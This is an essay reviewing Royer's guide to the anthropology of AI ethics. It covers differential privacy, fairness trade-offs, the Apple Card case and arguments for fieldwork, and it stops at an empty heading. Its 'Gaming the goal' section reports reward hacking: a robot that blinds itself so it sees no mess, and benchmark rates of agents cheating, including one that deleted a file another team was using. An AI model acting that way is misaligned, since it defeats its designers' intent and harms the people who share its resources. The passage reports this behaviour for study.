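# Alexandrine Royer's "The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI"

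## The guide, its author and its readers

Alexandrine Royer's *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* is a 46-page introduction to the ethics of artificial intelligence and to what anthropologists can add to it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit where Royer then worked, posted it on its website on 29 August 2020. On 7 October, Royer submitted it to arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before or without journal publication. The computer science bibliography dblp lists only the arXiv version. Royer reviews other people's research and reports no fieldwork of her own. Her 157 notes cite sources ranging from books and journal articles to *Wired*, *Forbes* and BBC News.

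Royer argues that engineers can reduce some harms by writing better algorithms, but somebody still has to decide what counts as private or fair, and how much accuracy to give up for privacy or fairness. She wants lawmakers, ethicists, community organisations and the wider public to make those decisions, because engineers and technology companies have their own habits and interests. She adds that the right answers differ from place to place, so people who study societies closely can catch problems that nobody would find by inspecting code.

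### Anthropology, ethnography and AI ethics

Anthropology is the study of how people live, think and organise themselves, usually through long stays among them. An anthropologist who studies a technology also studies the social arrangements around it. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in an open-access encyclopedia of anthropology, gives the example of an irrigation scheme that Sri Lanka began in the 1960s along the Mahaweli Ganga river. Settlers at the top of the system used too much water, and those at the bottom got too little, partly because of gravity and partly because the scheme lacked the procedures people in the area had long used to share water. Anthropologists approach AI in the same way. They ask, for instance, how different societies define intelligence, or which kinds of work people think a machine could do and what that implies about the worth of the people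 who do it now.

Ethnography, or fieldwork, means studying a group by taking part in its daily life, observing it and talking about it over months or years. The word "ethnography" also refers to the resulting written account. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) says fieldwork usually lasts one to three years, and she uses Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali to show what that time is for. Two owners would bet equal sums at even odds even when one bird was plainly outmatched, and a man might bet a large part of his yearly income on the losing side. Geertz looked at who was betting alongside whom and concluded that the men were betting for the sake of their alliances and to save face. Someone who recorded only the bets would have called the men irrational.

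AI ethics is the study of what is right and wrong in building and using AI, including questions of privacy, fairness and accountability. Some writers use the term for the rules themselves. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* (2026) defines it as the principles and rules that people should follow when they develop, apply and govern AI. Royer treats such rules as a starting point. She cites a review by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who found eight common themes in thirty-six sets of AI principles, including privacy, accountability and human control. In her view, people outside the industry still have to work out what these themes require in law, professional procedure and everyday routine.

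### How the guide proceeds

Royer opens the first half of the guide with Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence and the 1956 Dartmouth project that gave artificial intelligence its name, then lists harms. Her examples include racist search results, the use of Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar, and a recruiting tool that Amazon's engineers built and later dropped. The engineers had trained the tool on past applications in a male-dominated industry, and it learned to prefer male candidates, though nobody at Amazon had set out to exclude women. Royer concludes that removing such bias "is not just a technical problem, but a social one too".

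She then turns to technical remedies, relying mainly on *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. Next she discusses the pressure on data scientists to publish striking results, and Silicon Valley's record on diversity, lobbying and local inequality.

The second half starts with Franz Boas, one of anthropology's founders. Royer discusses how technology and culture change each other, the people whose choices shape an algorithm, and how expectations of privacy and fairness differ between countries. She then discusses foreign ownership of digital systems in poorer countries and who should control data about a community. She ends with work and medicine, two fields where she thinks ethnographers have the most to offer.

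Her notes show fairly well how she built the argument. The first 64 belong to the half on ethical problems in technology, and the remaining 93 to the anthropological half and the conclusion. She cites two works most often, in six notes each. Kearns and Roth's book appears only in the first half, and *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of social science research by Alexa Hagerty and Igor Rubinov, appears only later. The second half is therefore often a review that relies on an earlier review, which leaves its readers at some distance from the people the original researchers observed.

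### Royer and the institute

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2018, according to its *About* page. Its purpose is public education. Its report *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020) describes this work as teaching people about AI's effects on society and "equipping them to take action". *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), published a few months later, opens with a shorter description, "democratizing AI ethics literacy". The idea is that citizens and officials who understand how AI affects a society can take part in governing it. The institute publishes a plain-language dictionary and a newsletter that now has more than 15,000 subscribers, and it puts nothing behind a paywall. It also campaigns, for example in support of the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI.

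Royer was the institute's educational program manager, and the guide is what one would expect from someone in that job. It is free and introductory, and it favors more public control over technology.

Royer has a joint honours degree in history and anthropology from McGill University in Montreal, and an MPhil and a PhD in social anthropology from the University of Cambridge, according to Cambridge's *Dr Alexandrine Royer* page. She is now a postdoctoral affiliate there. For her MPhil she studied affective computing, technology said to detect, interpret or influence human emotions. She also joined JUST AI, a project on disability and technology that was led in part by Hagerty, who co-wrote the review Royer had cited so often. For her doctorate she spent fifteen months among start-ups in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, and she now studies venture capital funds that invest across Africa.

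Royer wrote the guide before most of this. When she recommended long fieldwork as a way to understand AI, she had not yet done her own in Kigali, and she based her case for it on her reading.

### Who the guide suits

In the introduction, Royer says she is writing for social scientists and, more generally, "those unfamiliar with the field". She observes that social scientists find it hard to keep up with technical change and that many do not know AI jargon. Her conclusion asks computer scientists, governments and policymakers to join in, though she does not write specifically for them.

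A social scientist will probably get most from the first half, where Royer explains a good deal of computer science. She covers statistical parity, under which a bank would lend to the same share of applicants from each group, and the Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs at which a designer cannot make a model fairer without making it less accurate. Everyday examples help, such as Uber drivers who log off at the same time to force fares up, or navigation apps that save one driver a few minutes but make traffic worse for everybody. After forty-odd pages, a sociologist should be able to follow the outline of a conversation with an engineer about fairness.

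Some of the technical explanation is shaky, though. Royer describes supervised learning as the use of data to make predictions about collective behaviour. Learning is "supervised" when people train the system on examples with the right answer attached, such as past loans with a record of who repaid. She also writes "natural learning processes" where she evidently means natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. These are small slips that a specialist would read past, but Royer's intended readers lack the knowledge to do so and might search for the wrong term.

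Complete newcomers will find the second half harder. Royer covers many studies there, most in a sentence or two, and seldom mentions how long a researcher stayed in the field or how many people took part, so it is difficult to tell findings from opinions. She defines the Pareto frontier "for those who are unfamiliar with the term", but in the anthropological half she doesn't define ethnography, the method she recommends. She introduces anthropology in a flattering light, as a discipline that questions what everyone else takes for granted, but as Schmer-Galunder acknowledges, anthropologists developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial administration. Royer devotes several pages to colonial patterns in technology without mentioning in them her own discipline's part in colonial rule. A newcomer would want to know about it before accepting anthropologists as guides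 to the subject.

The title may also mislead. Someone who wants to study AI ethnographically will need to know how to get access to a company, what to ask once inside, and how to handle consent and trade secrets. Royer does not explain how to do these things. Her text works better as an annotated reading list, and it is a good one, since it points a beginner to Diana Forsythe's early fieldwork among AI engineers and Nick Seaver's work on the people behind music recommendations. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's library entry grades the guide's readability as "Intermediate", which seems about right.

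The guide is also dated, because Royer wrote it two years before ChatGPT's release and the AI she discusses mostly scores loan applicants, recommends films and recognises faces. A newcomer in 2026 who mainly wants the anthropology would do better to start with Cearns's entry, which is also free and covers language models, AI companions and the "griefbots" that imitate dead people from their digital traces.

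### Uptake

Three records show the guide in circulation, but two come from organisations connected to the guide or its author. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which published the guide, put it in the headline of its newsletter *AI Ethics #22*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, names Royer as the guide's author in its profile *Alexandrine Royer*, which dates from when she was a student fellow there and about to start her doctorate. A publisher's announcement and a line in a biography are weak evidence that anyone else found the work useful. Royer's current Cambridge page mentions the institute but not the guide.

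The third record is more independent. We Count, the Inclusive Design Research Centre's project on AI and inclusion, chose to include the guide in its resource library. The entry's description repeats Royer's introduction almost word for word, so it is not a review. The tags are bias, ethics, fairness, research centre and trust, but not anthropology, which suggests that the cataloguer saw the guide as a general primer on AI ethics.

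Evidence of scholarly use is even scarcer. Two publications from 2026 cover much of the same ground, and at least one of them would probably cite the guide if it had become a standard reference. Cearns surveys the whole anthropology of AI without citing Royer. Schmer-Galunder uses anthropological concepts to criticise how engineers think about human values, and none of her 79 references is to the guide. These omissions are evidence against any claim that the guide shaped the field, although two reference lists are a small sample and cannot establish how often other scholars have cited it without a dated citation count.

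Both authors hold views similar to Royer's, but this doesn't mean she influenced them. In Cearns's case, shared reading is a better explanation. At least four works appear in both Cearns's reference list and Royer's notes: Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, Seaver's essay on what an anthropology of algorithms should do, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and a 2020 paper on decolonial AI by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. Schmer-Galunder's references have no title in common with Royer's notes, and she seems to have reached her views through Geertz and other classic anthropologists. In any case, scholars can easily use a review like Royer's without citing it, because they normally cite the studies they find through it instead.

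## The case for better algorithms and the guide's reply

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth teach at the University of Pennsylvania. In a lecture on their book, Kearns (2019) described them both as "card-carrying career researchers" in AI who work mainly on algorithm design. They propose to fix harmful algorithms by designing better ones. An engineer would write a social value such as privacy or fairness into the algorithm as a mathematical constraint, and the algorithm would perform its task as well as it could within that constraint.

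Their case rests partly on speed. A bank can run a new lending model on thousands of applicants in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to regulate it. The Santa Fe Institute, where Kearns is an external professor, describes laws, regulations and watchdog groups as "woefully inadequate on their own".

Engineers also know of faults that a lawmaker would probably miss. Kearns and Roth argue that hiding each applicant's sex from a model, though an obvious safeguard, no longer stops it from discriminating against women, because a model with enough other data will find a stand-in for sex, such as shopping habits. They would rather place limits on the model's decisions.

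The best argument for their approach is that precise rules are enforceable. If a law requires that a bank's rates of wrongly refusing good borrowers differ by at most two percentage points between two groups, an engineer can build that in and an inspector can test it. If the law only requires fair treatment, the bank and its critics can keep arguing about whether it complied. Precision also makes the trade-off between accuracy and principles visible. The journalist Daniel Akst, introducing an interview with Kearns, asks how much accuracy we would give up for our principles when lives are at stake, which nobody can answer without measuring both.

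### What differential privacy guarantees

The approach has worked best for privacy. Companies often try to protect people by deleting names and addresses from a data set, but Royer explains that a postcode, age range and sex can be enough to identify someone when an attacker compares them with other public records. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a particular person's record being in the data.

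Take an analysis M that includes some randomness, and two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one data set as with the other, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0, privacy would be perfect, but the results would be useless because they would not depend on the data at all.

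Randomized response is a simple way to meet this condition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and an honest taxpayer says "yes" with probability 1/4. If p is the true share of cheats, the expected share of "yes" answers is

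3p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + p/2

If 40% of people say "yes", p is 30%. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group, cheaters or non-cheaters, as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. Your answer still reveals something, because an observer who knew the 30% figure and saw your "yes" would put the chance that you cheated at about 56%, but you could say that the coin made you answer "yes".

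The added noise protects privacy but makes the survey less accurate, so somebody has to choose how much to add. With 1,000 people, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, against 1.4 if everyone simply told the truth, and the survey would need between four and five times as many people to make up the difference. Royer says that Apple and Google can add the noise on users' own devices because they have so much data that the errors largely cancel out. If a stricter survey required the truth only one time in ten, ε would fall to about 0.2, but the standard error with 1,000 people would rise to 16 points, making the survey nearly worthless.

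Royer describes the method correctly but misstates the idea behind it. She credits Cynthia Dwork, one of the method's inventors, with the principle that a data set should reveal nothing about a person beyond what the same data would reveal "without the individual's data removed". The "without" should be "with". Royer's wording compares the data set with itself, so any data set would satisfy the principle, however much it revealed.

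Even when stated correctly, the guarantee of differential privacy leaves a lot out. Royer's example is the fitness company Strava, which published a map of its users' exercise routes, built from three trillion GPS coordinates according to strategy+business' *The algorithmic trade-off between accuracy and ethics*. In places like Afghanistan's Helmand Province, almost all of the few users were on military bases, and their running routes showed where soldiers regularly moved. Differential privacy is a poor defence here because the secret belonged to the group, and removing one soldier's runs would hardly change the map. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups. For ten people, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), which raises it from 3 to 59,049 when ε is ln 3. Kearns and Roth say that the method does not protect "secrets that are embedded in the data of many people".

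### Choosing between kinds of fairness

Fairness is harder, because people disagree about what it is. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for loans, and 80 of the As and 40 of the Bs would repay. Even if the bank could tell exactly who would repay, lending to only those 120 people would mean approving 80% of group A and 40% of group B. To reach statistical parity, the bank could approve 60 people in each group, but then it would have to refuse 20 As who would have repaid and lend to 20 Bs who would default.

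| Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in approval rates | Repayers refused | Defaulters funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 points | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The first three rows lie on a trade-off curve called the Pareto frontier. Each one-point reduction in the gap adds one mistake, and full parity requires at least 40 mistakes. The last three rows all have full parity and 40 mistakes, so a computer programmed only to minimise mistakes and unfairness could choose any of them, but the applicants would care which. In the fourth row, 40 As lose loans they would have repaid and no Bs gain. In the last row, every repayer gets a loan, and the bank and the Bs who cannot repay bear the cost of 40 defaults.

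Real banks can't know in advance who will repay, so they use scores, and then different kinds of fairness conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that people who will repay have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who will default. They proved that a scoring system can meet all three conditions only if every outcome can be predicted perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate, which here is the share of people who repay.

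The loan example shows why. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. The balance conditions require each average to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so 0.8y + 0.2x = 0.8 in group A and 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4 in group B. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

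Royer cites Kleinberg for the claim that no model can balance false acceptances and false rejections across all groups. This is false, and it isn't what Kleinberg and colleagues proved. A bank that decided every application by tossing a coin would balance both, though it would lend very badly. The conflict arises only when the scores must also be calibrated, and it has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates across groups. Royer leaves out both the calibration requirement and the exceptions. The omission matters for her argument because the result applies no matter who or what assigns the scores. A panel of loan officers faces the same conflict as a computer, so handing the decision back to people would not remove it.

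A model can also be fair to large groups and unfair to smaller ones inside them. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women as applicants, and approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else. Men and women each have a 50% approval rate, and so do Black and white applicants, but no Black woman gets a loan. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Royer uses it to show that data scientists overlook people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Her source for the term is a paper by Kearns, Roth and two colleagues, who were looking for ways to detect and correct the problem. They don't settle which subgroups deserve protection. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and many would contain too few people to measure.

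### The Apple Card

Royer cites the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued for Apple, as a case of algorithmic discrimination. She writes that it gave men more credit than women even though its algorithm did not consider sex. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's founders then reported a similar experience.

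The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021, after Royer's guide came out. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through a neutral policy with unequal effects. Spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, sometimes because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Royer could not have known this in 2020, but she presented an allegation as an established fact, and the example should not be used in the form she gives it.

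The report doesn't establish that credit scoring is fair, though, because the examiners compared women with men who had similar credit histories, and those histories may themselves result from past discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledges this and gives the example of payday lenders, who typically don't report repayments, while unpaid loans often show up on credit reports. Someone who relies on such loans can damage their credit score but has little chance to improve it. A card can therefore pass a test of equal treatment for similar applicants but fail a test of statistical parity, and the law in this case mostly concerns equal treatment.

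### Gaming the goal

Both users and machines can frustrate a well-specified goal. Kearns and Roth illustrate the problem with users through navigation apps. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either a motorway, which always takes 60 minutes, or a back road, which takes 60 minutes when all of them use it and proportionally less when fewer do. The back road is never slower, so an app that serves each driver separately sends everyone there, and everyone takes an hour. If the app sent half of them down each road, the back road would take 30 minutes and the average would fall to 45. Kearns and Roth would design the app to minimise total driving time. As Royer points out, somebody then has to persuade 500 drivers to take the slower motorway, perhaps by having drivers take turns.

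In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its stated goal in a way its designer did not want. Royer takes her example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A designer rewards a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, and it switches off its own vision. Robots that clean more use more cleaning supplies, but if the designer rewards the robot for using supplies instead, it wastes them. This makes it hard to turn values into numbers, because a system rewarded for its score will exploit any difference between the number and the value.

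The robot was hypothetical, but testers now measure the same behaviour in working systems. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. He describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

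These results give some support to both sides. Such different rates suggest that developers can do a great deal about reward hacking, as Kearns and Roth would expect. But the agent in Faisal's example did free up the space. What it did counts as cheating only because people who share storage expect each other to leave files in use alone, and somebody at Gray Swan had to know that and write it into the test.

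### Royer's reply

Royer accepts the engineers' methods. She replies that mathematics can be used to lay out the choices but not to make them, and that the people who currently make them have their own interests.

Royer says technology firms spend their lobbying budgets opposing privacy initiatives and rules on online advertising, which is a direct reason to doubt that they would choose a small ε if left alone. Her staffing figures are much less useful. White and Asian employees held 87% to 90% of roles at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and men held about 80% of engineering jobs. The makeup of the workforce may well affect which faults engineers notice, but she doesn't show that it does, and she asserts without evidence that it explains why digital assistants have female voices. She also brings up homelessness around San Francisco, which has little bearing on whether a company can build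 a fair lending model.

Royer could have made better use of the Apple Card as an example of commercial pressure. The New York examiners found that deadlines had left Goldman Sachs unprepared for customers who wanted to question their credit limits. The bank's contract with Apple exposed it to $25 million in damages for a 90-day delay, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in its *Consent Order* (2024). On 16 August 2019, the bank's board received a warning about the system for handling disputed charges, but the card launched that month anyway, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* page. The order concerned disputes and marketing, not sex discrimination, and a fairness constraint in the lending model would not have prevented any of these problems.

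Royer argues that researchers have incentives too, since data scientists gain from publishing striking results and leave out their failures. If 1,000 teams test a useless method and each accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, about 50 will wrongly conclude that it works, and those are the ones likely to publish. She adds that outsiders often can't check results from company laboratories, where code is secret and experiments need enormous computing power. This is a fair criticism, but Kearns and Roth make it as well. A review quoted by the bookseller BookCurl lists data-driven scientific discovery among the main subjects of their book, alongside privacy and fairness. Royer has no note citing the book in this part of the guide, so a reader could easily think she was raising a point they had missed. She might have mentioned that Kearns also led applied research at the bank Morgan Stanley when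 the book came out (Carnegie Council, 2019), though there is no sign that this influenced what he and Roth wrote.

The two sides also agree that society should choose the values. Kearns and Roth present the trade-off curve as a menu from which society chooses. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, they hold that algorithms have no moral character and that the responsibility is ours. Penn Engineering, where both teach, says in its account of the book that the conscious and unconscious biases of an algorithm's creators determine its trade-offs, which fits Royer's own argument. The reply that "better algorithms are only part of the solution" is therefore a weak objection to Kearns and Roth.

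One remaining disagreement is about who defines the options. Before anyone can pick a point on the curve for the loan example, somebody has to decide whether unfairness means a gap in approval rates or a gap in wrongful refusals, and whether A and B are the right groups to compare. If the bank's engineers decide this, the public votes on a question the engineers have already framed. Royer touches on this when she asks whether we are comfortable with fairness as a point on a statistical curve. This is the most important part of her reply, and it deserved more space than Silicon Valley's failings.

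They also differ on how much to expect from law. Royer expects more from it, and points to the European Union's data protection rules, under which Google soon faced a €50 million fine. The Apple Card case is mixed evidence. The regulator took 16 months to report, long after public pressure had led the bank to change its appeals policy. But the federal law against sex discrimination in lending dates from the 1970s, decades before the algorithm. The examiners enforced it with a statistical test, which suggests that precise definitions are as useful to regulators as to engineers.

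Royer also thinks no algorithm should make certain decisions, such as whether to kill someone in war. A better constraint does not address that objection, which is about whether to build the system at all.

Royer's own proposal is vague on its most important point. She wants people outside the industry to decide what algorithms should enforce, but doesn't say how they would decide or what should happen when they disagree. They are bound to disagree, since expectations of privacy differ even between Germany and the United States. They would also need to know which choices engineers are already making on their behalf. If the anthropologist Nick Seaver is right that people shape every part of an algorithm, many of those choices will never appear on a trade-off curve, and someone will have to watch the engineers at work to find them.

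## The case for fieldwork among the people who build and use AI

Royer wants someone to watch engineers at work because she sees AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and habits that make it work. If she is right, an inspector who reads only the code will miss part of what determines who gets a loan or which song is picked. Builders' assumptions also shape the result, and builders may never have stated them because nobody around them disagreed. Interviews are of limited help because, as Royer notes, citing the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, what people say they do often differs from what an observer sees them do. This is also true of users. Robots are popular in Japan, but many elderly people there have refused robot carers and asked for a human.

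The case for fieldwork is reasonable, but it needs evidence that fieldworkers find important things that cheaper methods would miss. Royer takes her evidence from a handful of earlier studies, and she simplifies most of them.

### Watching the builders

Forsythe studied the builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. To build one that diagnosed headaches, for example, a knowledge engineer would interview a doctor, turn the answers into rules and write a program that applied them to new patients. The engineer had to decide whom to interview, what to ask and which answers counted as knowledge, and could easily miss anything the doctor did without thinking.

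Govia (2020), in *Coproduction, Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes Forsythe's ethnography of a community of AI researchers in the early 1990s. Forsythe concluded that the researchers worked with local knowledge, not universal common sense. They saw writing code and building systems as the core of their work, so social questions tended to fall outside it.

Royer puts more weight on who the engineers were. She reports that many were white, middle-class Western men and that their systems "inevitably" reflected their interests and perspectives. She doesn't say how long Forsythe stayed, how many engineers she observed or what any particular system got wrong. Royer's emphasis also suggests a different remedy, which is to hire different engineers. But if the problem is what engineers learn to count as work, a more varied team with the same training may well leave out the same things.

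Govia's study of AI specialists in Canada suggests that engineers can notice such gaps when someone asks. A computer science professor told her that "most of AI is building machines that have nothing to do with human beings", and added that this was really weird when you thought about it. His work drew on Interact, a program that predicts emotional reactions from dictionaries with labels such as "Germany 2007" and "Northern Ireland 1977". Govia objects that the program treats each place as having a uniform culture. A programmer could check that Interact runs correctly without coming across this assumption.

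Around 2010, Nick Seaver began studying people who make music recommendation systems. He interviewed some of them repeatedly over several years, went to their research conferences and eventually did a three-month internship at a company he calls Whisper, as he told the podcast Reimagining the Internet in *Slaps Roof of Algorithm*.

In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver (2018) describes how a Whisper engineer called Brad tested a program that generated playlists. Brad would change a setting, such as the weight given to tempo, and listen to the result. If he liked it, he asked a teammate to listen, and then the whole team and their manager might try it. After that, the change went to the rest of the company and to small groups of users, who didn't know they were testing anything. If those users listened less, the manager might undo the change.

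Royer writes that Whisper's engineers "snuck" their own musical preferences into the algorithm, but Brad wasn't hiding his. The team tested its work by listening, and people in the business often told Seaver that caring about music made their systems better. A company could stop its engineers from secretly adding their preferences, but it would still need somebody's taste to judge a playlist.

Seaver's most persuasive example is from 2015, when Google's photo service labelled a picture of a Black programmer and his friend as "gorillas". The programmer complained on Twitter, and a manager replied within hours. By the next day, engineers had removed the label by blocking the system from naming most non-human primates. Nobody could explain this change by studying the algorithm alone.

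### AllDone and the hospital kiosk

Benjamin Shestakofsky spent 19 months at a San Francisco start-up he calls AllDone, which matched customers with local tradespeople online. He took a job there in exchange for research access, according to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine.

Shestakofsky (2017), in *Working Algorithms*, found that managers at AllDone kept giving people new kinds of work as the company grew. At first, contractors in the Philippines collected information by hand because the engineers had no time to automate the job. Later, telephone agents explained the website to confused sellers. When AllDone tried to make more money, the agents persuaded sellers to keep paying, and other workers watched for sellers who dodged the new rules. Shestakofsky calls the work of standing in for software "computational labour" and the work of helping people put up with it "emotional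 labour".

Royer had already written about this study in a *Research summary* (2020) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and she reused much of that text in the guide. In the summary, she warned readers not to extrapolate too far from a single case and said that a larger company with more money might behave differently. She left both cautions out of the guide and used AllDone to support a general claim that AI will continue to need a great deal of human labour. But you would expect a small firm short of engineers to use people for work that software could do.

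The study is also old. Royer dates most of the observations to 2011, but Shestakofsky gives 2012 and 2013 in a post for CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology. An AI agent could now do much of the information gathering that AllDone gave to its contractors. The study does show the value of fieldwork, but anthropologists can't take credit for it, because Shestakofsky's doctorate was in sociology, with a 2018 dissertation also called *Working Algorithms*.

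The hospital kiosk is the most useful of Royer's cases. It asked women a fixed series of questions to identify those who probably had a simple urinary infection and could get treatment sooner. The designers first tried it at an urgent care clinic, where about half the women staff sent to it qualified, and nearly all of those were satisfied. They then took it to four emergency departments in California, but after two and a half years only one wanted to keep it.

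Ackerman, Tebb and colleagues (2012), in *Benefit or burden?*, tried to explain why. Sara Ackerman, an anthropologist, spent 20 hours observing the four departments, mostly in waiting rooms and at triage, and did 31 interviews with staff and researchers. At a hospital she calls East, which never approved the kiosk, staff had asked in advance where it would stand, how it would protect patients' privacy and who would send women to it. They also worried about fairness. One research worker there said it was hard to justify moving someone with a urinary infection ahead of a homeless patient with a broken arm.

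Royer says the kiosk succeeded in trials and was then a "total failure" in emergency departments. But the designers also ran a randomised trial in three of the four departments, which confirmed that the kiosk's recommendations were accurate and that women who used it waited less. The kiosk failed because staff were reluctant to refer women to it and fewer women qualified than the designers had expected.

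### What test results leave out

I think the best argument for fieldwork is that researchers who rely on data about a system's outputs can answer only the questions somebody thought to ask. A kiosk trial, for example, can measure accuracy and waiting times for the women who use the kiosk, but its records omit any woman the nurses never send there. A later review, *The use of kiosks to improve triage efficiency in the emergency department*, covered several kiosk studies, and only Ackerman's had examined how staff satisfaction affects adoption.

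Consent is another example. An app's records show that a parent accepted the terms, but the anthropologist Veronica Barassi said in a 2023 interview for the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Anthropology and Algorithms* that parents often can't refuse without shutting their families out of important parts of everyday life. She had studied the collection of children's data for years, and still had to sign up to Google Classroom for her daughter during the pandemic.

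Royer later produced a finding of this kind herself. According to her University of Cambridge page, the affective computing scientists she studied for her MPhil judged their tools not only by how well they read users' emotions but also by whether they prompted users to regulate them. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because anyone who runs one has already assumed that accuracy is the aim. Her finding also raises the ethical question of who decides which feelings a person ought to control, which the guide's discussion of privacy and fairness doesn't cover. In a conference abstract, *Making humans into machines* (2021), Royer worried that emotion-recognition tools that train schoolchildren and autistic people might treat any departure from Western norms of behaviour as something to correct, though she presented this as a risk and not as a result.

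Output data can still show things that fieldwork can't. Royer's Brookings article, *The wellness industry's risky embrace of AI-driven mental health care*, takes its evidence of racial bias from Lauren Rhue, who found that two leading emotion-recognition systems gave Black basketball players more negative scores than white ones. Rhue had to compare the scores to establish this. Fieldwork with the developers might have helped explain the gap but would not have measured it.

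### Can fieldworkers predict failures?

Royer also makes the bolder claim that anthropologists can help predict failures. She says so three times, and in her conclusion she promises help in finding the areas where AI systems "are likely to wreak havoc". Most of her cases don't support this claim, because researchers explained the failures after they happened. Ackerman joined the kiosk project in its last month. Facebook's translation software had already missed the abuse in *kalar*, a Burmese slur, during the violence in Myanmar. In Brazil, Facebook had translated "like" with a word that means "enjoy", and people were reluctant to click it under videos of murdered Indigenous activists. A fluent speaker of Burmese or Portuguese could probably have foreseen these problems, so hiring local speakers makes sense, but the cases hardly justify paying for a year of fieldwork.

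The staff at East Hospital, not an anthropologist, came up with the list of questions that comes closest to a successful prediction. Similar problems applied at all four hospitals, but the other three approved the kiosk fairly quickly, so a fieldworker who had asked around at one of them might have come away reassured. Royer's clearest example of useful foresight is commercial. The anthropologist Grant McCracken noticed that people liked to watch many episodes in a row, and Netflix redesigned its service around the habit.

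A fair test would be to have fieldworkers, engineers and front-line staff each write down, before a launch, what they expect to go wrong. Researchers would then have to count the false alarms as well as the hits, since anyone who lists fifty possible problems will probably include one that happens. Royer describes no such study.

In the interview for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, Seaver makes the more modest claim that critics who understood how engineers think about their work might have anticipated how companies would respond to criticism. For example, if critics complain that a system ignores context, its engineers will try to add whatever they think context is. Fieldworkers seem much better placed to predict how people will respond than to predict what software will do.

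### Access, secrecy and single sites

Anyone following Royer's advice would have to work out the method from the studies she cites. Shestakofsky got in by working for the company. Seaver needed several years. One company formally turned him down and let him in only after someone there invited him, and he thinks access has probably become harder since. Govia relied on interviews, talks and a conference, and had seven key respondents. The kiosk's designers asked Ackerman to join them, which gave her access but made them her employers, informants and co-authors. To limit their influence, they contributed only after she had finished a first draft. She could not interview any patients because the staff sent nobody to the kiosk while she was there.

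Seaver advises ethnographers not to mistake a company's secrets for the thing they want to know, because an ethnographer who only uncovers secrets is telling us what some employee already knew. That is good advice for someone who wants to understand how engineers think about music. But a regulator may need to know a secret of this kind, such as whether a company ignored a safety warning, and a legal power to demand documents would be more useful for that than an anthropologist. Seaver's essay also has a note listing research on how to study elite and secretive groups, which Royer could have passed on to her readers.

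Fieldwork at one site can show that something happens and how it happens, but not how often. Seaver warns against assuming that Google's search engine, predictive policing and Netflix's recommendations all follow a single logic. Royer nevertheless applies Seaver's findings among music engineers to algorithms in general. A study of builders also can't show what happens to users. When people ask Seaver how recommendations have changed the way we listen to music, he says he doesn't know, and he doubts that the developers do either.

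### "No wicked autonomy"

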